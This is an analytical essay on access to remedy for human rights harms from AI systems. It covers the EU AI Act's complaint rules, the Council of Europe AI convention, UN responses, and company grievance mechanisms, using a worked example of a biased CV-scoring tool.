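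Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, goes further in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* (2025). He argues for a dedicated authority to oversee the public sector's use of AI, and for more emphasis on prevention because AI can harm so many people at once. He also wants governments to slow their adoption of AI until they have the necessary rules and institutions.

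Robodebt supports the argument for prevention. Complaints and lawsuits against the averaging formula took years to stop its use, whereas a central authority that had to approve the formula in advance could have spared hundreds of thousands of people a false debt. But such an authority may know less about welfare or policing than the regulators already working in those fields. Governments may also be reluctant to give it the power it would need to stop a department from using a system. People would still need individual remedies, since some harmful systems would get through.

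### Who can complain under the EU AI Act?

The Working Group uses the EU AI Act as its example of weak enforcement, but much of its account is wrong or incomplete. It says there is a right to complain about upstream providers to the European AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. It also criticises the Act for not providing for individuals to be represented and for not letting public interest organisations complain.

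Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been infringed complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. Individuals, companies and associations can all complain, including public interest organisations, and they don't have to show that the infringement harmed them.

Under Article 89, only "downstream providers" have the right to complain to the AI Office. These are companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model. A start-up could use this right against the developer of the model in its product, but a loan applicant could not.

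Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions. Approved organisations can therefore go to court on behalf of consumers when a business breaks the Act, to seek an order stopping the practice or redress such as compensation. This could help bank customers, but not job applicants or people claiming welfare.

The Working Group is right that there is a gap in representation. The GDPR lets a person ask a non-profit organisation to file a complaint in her name, but the AI Act has no equivalent. An organisation can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, but only in its own name.

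A bigger weakness is that the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision on her case, let alone compensation, although the market surveillance authority must take her complaint into account in its work. The GDPR is stronger here because people can go to court if a data protection authority fails to deal with their complaint or to update them within three months. The delay to the rules on high-risk systems also weakens Article 85 for now. People can already complain about banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but until December 2027 they will have few breaches of the Act to cite in a complaint about an ordinary credit-scoring tool.

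### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers remedy more fully. Under Article 14, each party must ensure that accessible and effective remedies are available when AI systems violate human rights. Parties must also ensure that organisations document systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that affected people get enough information to contest a decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. People must be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 26 requires oversight bodies to have the powers, expertise and resources they need, which closely matches what the Working Group asks for.

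The convention requires States to provide remedies only to the extent that their existing international obligations do, and in a way that is consistent with their own legal systems. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but, as the Working Group points out, it lets each State decide how far to apply its measures to other companies. A welfare claimant whose agency uses AI would therefore benefit more clearly than a customer whose bank does. The convention also has exemptions for national security and defence, and it doesn't set up its own court or international complaints body.

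The Working Group calls the convention the first legally binding international instrument in the field, but it was not yet in force when the report came out. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Signatories must also ratify the convention to be bound by it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members.

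### How governments and the UN have responded

When the Working Group presented its report on 19 June 2025, several governments supported its position on remedy in general terms. According to GCHRAGD's summary, Armenia agreed on the need for integrated remedy processes with adequate enforcement, and said it was piloting AI to detect tax fraud. Malaysia shared the concern that opaque systems can undermine access to remedy, and pointed to the National AI Office it had set up in 2024. Switzerland welcomed the call to document bias and ensure effective remedy. Ecuador was the most specific, saying that companies should provide reparation and not just a way to file claims. Egypt supported common standards on efficient remedy but wanted companies to apply the Guiding Principles voluntarily. The summary does not record any of the five taking up the proposal to shift the burden of proof.

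India objected to a passage about the use of AI to flag human rights defenders in the country, calling it an unverified claim. In its *Statement by India during the Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group* (2025), the Permanent Mission of India, Geneva said that India's constitution and laws already provide "robust protections and judicial recourse for privacy breaches". People in India can bring constitutional claims over privacy. But the 2023 data protection law that India cited was not yet in force, and it provides for fines payable to the State rather than compensation for the people affected.

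The Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution specifically on AI, resolution 63/15, on 6 October 2026. Bangladesh and other Global South countries led the work on it, according to Velez (2026) in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*. The preamble includes "access to effective remedies" among the things to promote, with transparency, accountability and human oversight, as Yuval Shany explains in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The resolution also calls on States to take appropriate measures against the harm AI does to human rights. States adopted it without a vote, which suggests that its general aim is uncontroversial, but Council resolutions are not binding, so a claimant could not sue on the basis of this one.

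Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. Civil society organisations, in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), regret that it doesn't sufficiently address the harms of AI-enabled surveillance and say it could have been stronger on historically marginalised groups. Most of the human rights rulings that the Working Group cites concern surveillance, so the first criticism is about the area where courts have done the most.

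The UN human rights office made more concrete proposals in a 2026 report on how States should carry out human rights due diligence for AI. It recommends public registries of the systems governments use, independent impact assessments and a right to challenge AI-assisted decisions, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. The Working Group had only reported support for letting people request human review. The term "AI-assisted" is broad and could cover decisions that an official approves after reading a computer's recommendation. For someone facing a false welfare debt, the value of a right to challenge would depend largely on whether the agency had to stop collecting the money while it considered her case.

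## What redress should companies that use AI provide?

A company can remedy some harms faster than a court or regulator because it can change its own decision. A bank could reconsider a refused loan within days, whereas people affected by Robodebt waited years for redress. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wants companies to run or join an operational-level grievance mechanism, so that people can complain directly to the company whose use of AI harmed them.

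### What the Working Group asks for

The Working Group says companies can adapt their existing complaints processes to AI, but it doesn't explain how. At a minimum, the staff who handle complaints would need access to the AI system's records, and someone would need the authority to overrule the system. Staff would also have to accept complaints from people who only suspect that AI was involved. Recording which system each complaint concerns would help the company spot faults that affect many people.

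Based on a submission by the Optim.ai Foundation, the Working Group suggests grievance mechanisms for pricing algorithms. These would suit overcharges too small to justify a lawsuit. One successful complaint could lead the company to refund every affected customer, since it has the payment records.

The Working Group heard support for human review of AI decisions but does not include it in its recommendations to companies. The UN human rights office does recommend access to human review, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

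A review is only useful if the reviewer looks at the case afresh. Someone who starts from the system's score and has two minutes per file will probably confirm most of its decisions. The staff time needed for proper reviews depends on how many people request one. If an employer rejects 10,000 applicants, 2% of them request a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews will take 50 hours. Human reviewers can be biased too, so the employer should check whether they correct the system's errors or repeat them.

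The Working Group also wants companies to give people information they can understand and to request their consent before deploying AI. Consent is a weak safeguard when refusing means losing the chance of a job or a loan. According to GCHRAGD, the Chair spoke only of requiring consent as far as possible when answering questions at the Human Rights Council. A company shouldn't treat consent to AI screening as agreement to a discriminatory result.

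### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

What a company owes depends on how it was involved. Principles 19 and 22, in the United Nations text of the Guiding Principles, draw these distinctions:

| The company's involvement | What it should do about the harm | Should it provide remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | Yes, alone or with others |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop its own contribution and use its leverage to reduce the rest | Yes, alone or with others |
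| It is only linked to the harm, through its products, services or operations and a business partner | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | Not required, though it may help |

For example, an employer buys a tool that scores CVs out of 100. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. The developer trained the tool on the careers of people promoted at other companies. Few of them had taken a long break from work, so the tool deducts 15 points for any break of more than a year. One applicant took 18 months off after having a baby. The deduction lowers her score from 66 to 51, and the employer rejects her. Women take such breaks more often than men, so the tool puts them at a disadvantage.

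The employer caused the harm because it set the pass mark and rejected her. Buying the tool in good faith does not excuse it. Under the commentary to principle 22, a company should help put right the harm it causes, even if it had the best policies and did not foresee the harm.

The developer contributed to the harm, because the deduction came from the way it trained the tool. It could better argue that it was only linked to the harm if it had warned the employer about the deduction and offered a way to switch it off. The cloud company that hosts the tool is probably only linked to the harm. It should use any influence it has over the developer, but it wouldn't be expected to compensate the applicant.

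In 2017 the UN human rights office advised, in a case about banks, that a company linked to a harm may come to contribute to it by failing to take reasonable steps once it knows about the harm. A developer whose customer ignores its warnings could therefore owe remedy if it learns about the misuse and carries on as before.

Principle 22 is weak here because it applies when companies "identify" that they have caused or contributed to harm. An employer that never tests its tool may not identify any harm, and a developer can deny that it contributed. The applicant might then need a court or regulator to decide the matter.

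### What should the applicant receive?

With an explanation, the applicant would know why she scored 51, but she still wouldn't have an interview. In 2017 the Working Group told the United Nations General Assembly that people should have access to a "bouquet of remedies", meaning they may need several kinds at once, such as compensation and an apology.

If the job is still open, a member of staff should read her application without seeing the score and interview her if she meets the standard. If the employer has already filled the job, it could offer her an interview for the next similar vacancy and compensate her for the lost chance. If one in five interviewees gets the job, and it pays €6,000 a year more than she earns now, her lost chance was worth about €1,200 for the first year. She should also receive compensation for the discrimination itself, which she suffered whether or not she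 would have got the job.

The employer also needs to look beyond her case, because the tool made the same deduction for everyone who had taken a long break. Those who scored between 45 and 59 would have passed without the deduction. The employer can find them in its records and should contact them without waiting for complaints. Automated decisions can be easier to put right than human ones in this respect, since it would be much harder to find everyone a prejudiced manager had turned down.

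The developer should correct the tool, help the employer rescore past applications and warn its other customers, who have probably rejected people for the same reason. The Working Group notes that many businesses buy AI from the same developers and could alert one another to risks. The Guiding Principles don't specify how the employer and the developer should split the cost of compensation. It would be fairest for the employer to pay the applicant promptly and recover the developer's share later, as the GDPR allows when organisations share responsibility for data processing.

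### Can the employer make the developer help?

The developer may refuse to cooperate, especially if helping would mean admitting a fault. The Working Group says in its analysis that buyers can require this help, but its formal recommendations leave this out. The recommendation on leverage mentions only encouraging "rights-respecting business conduct", and the one on tenders covers due diligence and reporting on risks but not remedy.

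An employer has the most leverage over the developer before signing the contract. It could require the developer to supply scoring records within ten working days of a complaint, correct confirmed faults, and pay a share of any compensation. A large retailer could probably get these terms, but a business with ten employees and a standard subscription could not.

The commentary to principle 19 suggests that a company with too little leverage could work with others to gain more. The Working Group agrees, and gives the example of the Business Council for Ethics of AI, a joint initiative of companies and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. But the council's members include businesses that develop AI as well as those that deploy it, so it isn't a group of buyers that could bargain with developers.

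If nothing else works, the employer should consider ending the contract. This would protect future applicants but would not help those the employer has already rejected. It could make things worse for them if the employer lost access to the scoring records, so the employer should get copies before cancelling.

### How good are existing company mechanisms?

The Working Group writes that several businesses have already set up measures of this kind but names only Accenture, a consulting and technology company. It says Accenture has a clear procedure for staff and "other stakeholders" to raise concerns about the deployment of AI. This comes from a submission by another organisation, Hakakire Legal Consult. The Working Group gives no complaint figures or outcomes, and Accenture doesn't appear to have published any for this procedure.

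The procedure seems to do best on two of the eight criteria in principle 31: accessibility, because people outside the company can use it, and predictability, because the steps are apparently clear. Even on these, it would help to know which languages it covers, how long it takes and whether complainants are protected from reprisals. There is no evidence on the other six criteria, such as whether people trust the procedure, can get independent advice or have received a remedy that meets human rights standards. The Working Group's statement that the procedure ensures problems are "addressed effectively" is therefore unsupported.

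A channel for raising concerns may not be a grievance mechanism. For example, an employee could use it to warn that a CV tool is biased, and the company might fix the tool without offering anything to the applicants the tool had harmed. Accenture also builds and installs AI systems for other companies, so people harmed by those systems may not know Accenture was involved.

The food delivery company Just Eat may be a more useful model. In 2021 it signed a collective agreement in Spain that gave workers rights to information about algorithms and created a commission to supervise changes to them. The Working Group presents this as an example of good communication, not remedy. But Just Eat negotiated the agreement with unions, which comes closer to the dialogue that principle 31 calls for. If the commission could also reopen decisions about individual workers, it would be close to a proper grievance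 mechanism.

The B-Tech project of the UN human rights office (OHCHR) applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Its *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021) recommends that mechanisms cover the broad range of human rights a company may affect. It also encourages companies to consider how their mechanism fits with other routes to remedy, and to explore working together.

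Employers that use the same CV tool could, for instance, fund a joint complaints body. It could compare results across employers, which no single employer could do, and would have more influence over the developer. The Working Group suggests that independent bodies could handle grievances, though it refers only to improving their "perceived neutrality and independence". Actual independence matters more, and a body funded by employers would need safeguards, such as fixed funding and a board that includes workers' representatives.

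OHCHR B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021) treats affected people as the best judges of whether a remedy is effective. A company should therefore ask complainants whether the outcome solved their problem, and not just count the cases it has closed.

The UN human rights office presented its own report on technology companies and AI, A/HRC/59/32, at the same Council session as the Working Group's. It recommends that companies developing or implementing AI set up effective grievance mechanisms, according to Centro Diritti Umani's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*. If both reports' recommendations took effect, the rejected applicant could complain to the employer or the developer. Each might send her to the other, so whichever company receives the complaint first should stay responsible for getting her an answer.

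### Should companies have binding duties?

The Guiding Principles don't entitle the applicant to any of this. At the Council session in June 2025, the Sikh Human Rights Group, a non-governmental organisation, called the lack of direct obligations for transnational corporations a key loophole. According to GCHRAGD, it argued that the Working Group relied mainly on regulation by States, and that companies could act with impunity if they had no binding duties of their own.

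The Institute for NGO Research praised the Guiding Principles as a positive and collaborative tool and accused some other UN experts of misrepresenting them as a punitive framework for boycotting and sanctioning companies.

The history of the Guiding Principles explains much of their approach. In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft norms that would have given companies direct human rights duties, but governments declined to adopt them the following year. The Council later endorsed the non-binding Guiding Principles without a vote. They apply to companies of every size and leave States free to pass binding laws. The Working Group recommends that States require human rights due diligence.

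The Sikh Human Rights Group also understates what existing law can do. Many countries already ban employers from discriminating in hiring. Developers' liability is less certain, but in July 2024 a US federal court allowed a discrimination claim against a developer to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley had applied unsuccessfully for over 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether its software had discriminated.

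But the objection is right about companies that ignore the Guiding Principles, because an employer with no complaints process faces no penalty under them. Mandatory due diligence would only partly solve this. A regulator could fine the employer for failing to check its tool, but the applicant would get compensation only if the law also gave her a claim. According to GCHRAGD, the Chair told the Council that liability rules needed attention too, but the Working Group doesn't mention them in its written recommendations.

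### Where binding rules stand

Governments have been negotiating a UN treaty on business and human rights for over a decade. At the October 2025 session, the chair of the talks said he intended to finish it within two years, according to ESCR-Net (2026), a network that campaigns for the treaty. The next session was due on 19–23 October 2026.

Governments still disagree about liability, which courts could hear cases, and whether a treaty should cover all businesses or only transnational ones. A treaty limited to transnational companies might not help someone rejected by a purely domestic employer. The drafts would also place duties on States to pass laws, not directly on companies. ESCR-Net reports that corporate lobbyists promoted voluntary approaches based on the Guiding Principles as an alternative to a treaty. This supports the Sikh Human Rights Group's worry that voluntary standards can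 delay binding ones.

The EU's 2024 due diligence directive included EU-wide rules on when victims could sue companies. The EU removed those rules when it revised the directive in early 2026, so victims now depend on each country's liability law. If that law makes a company liable for breaching its due diligence duties, the victim must be able to obtain full compensation. The revised directive applies only from July 2029 and only to very large companies, which for EU companies means those with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover.

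Companies covered by the directive will have to run a complaints procedure and provide remedy for harm they cause alone or jointly with others. A very large employer would therefore have to accept complaints about its CV tool if they concerned rights the directive protects. A developer of the same size would have to examine its own design work but not how its customers use the tool, because the directive covers business partners further down the chain only when they distribute, transport or store a company's products for it.

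The UK government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would require human rights due diligence from UK businesses with a global turnover of over £350 million, and from foreign businesses with a UK turnover above that amount. *Responsible Business Conduct* (Sarwar, 2026), the trade minister's statement to Parliament, explains that they would have to identify, assess and address risks of human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. The statement gives no date for the law and does not mention compensation for victims. It describes a regulator's powers over goods made with forced labour, but not over harmful services such as a biased recruitment tool.

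The Corporate Justice Coalition (2026), which has campaigned for such a law for almost a decade, welcomed the plan but questioned whether victims would have real access to justice. It also objected to the plan's high turnover threshold and its exclusion of the public sector, including government agencies that use AI to assess benefit claims.

The law might still help claimants indirectly. In Law360's *UK Human Rights Plans Could Bolster Claims With Paper Trail*, lawyers said the law could expose companies to more litigation by creating a record of what they knew and how they responded. If the employer's due diligence files showed that it knew about the deduction for career breaks and kept using the tool, the applicant could use those files as evidence in an ordinary discrimination claim.
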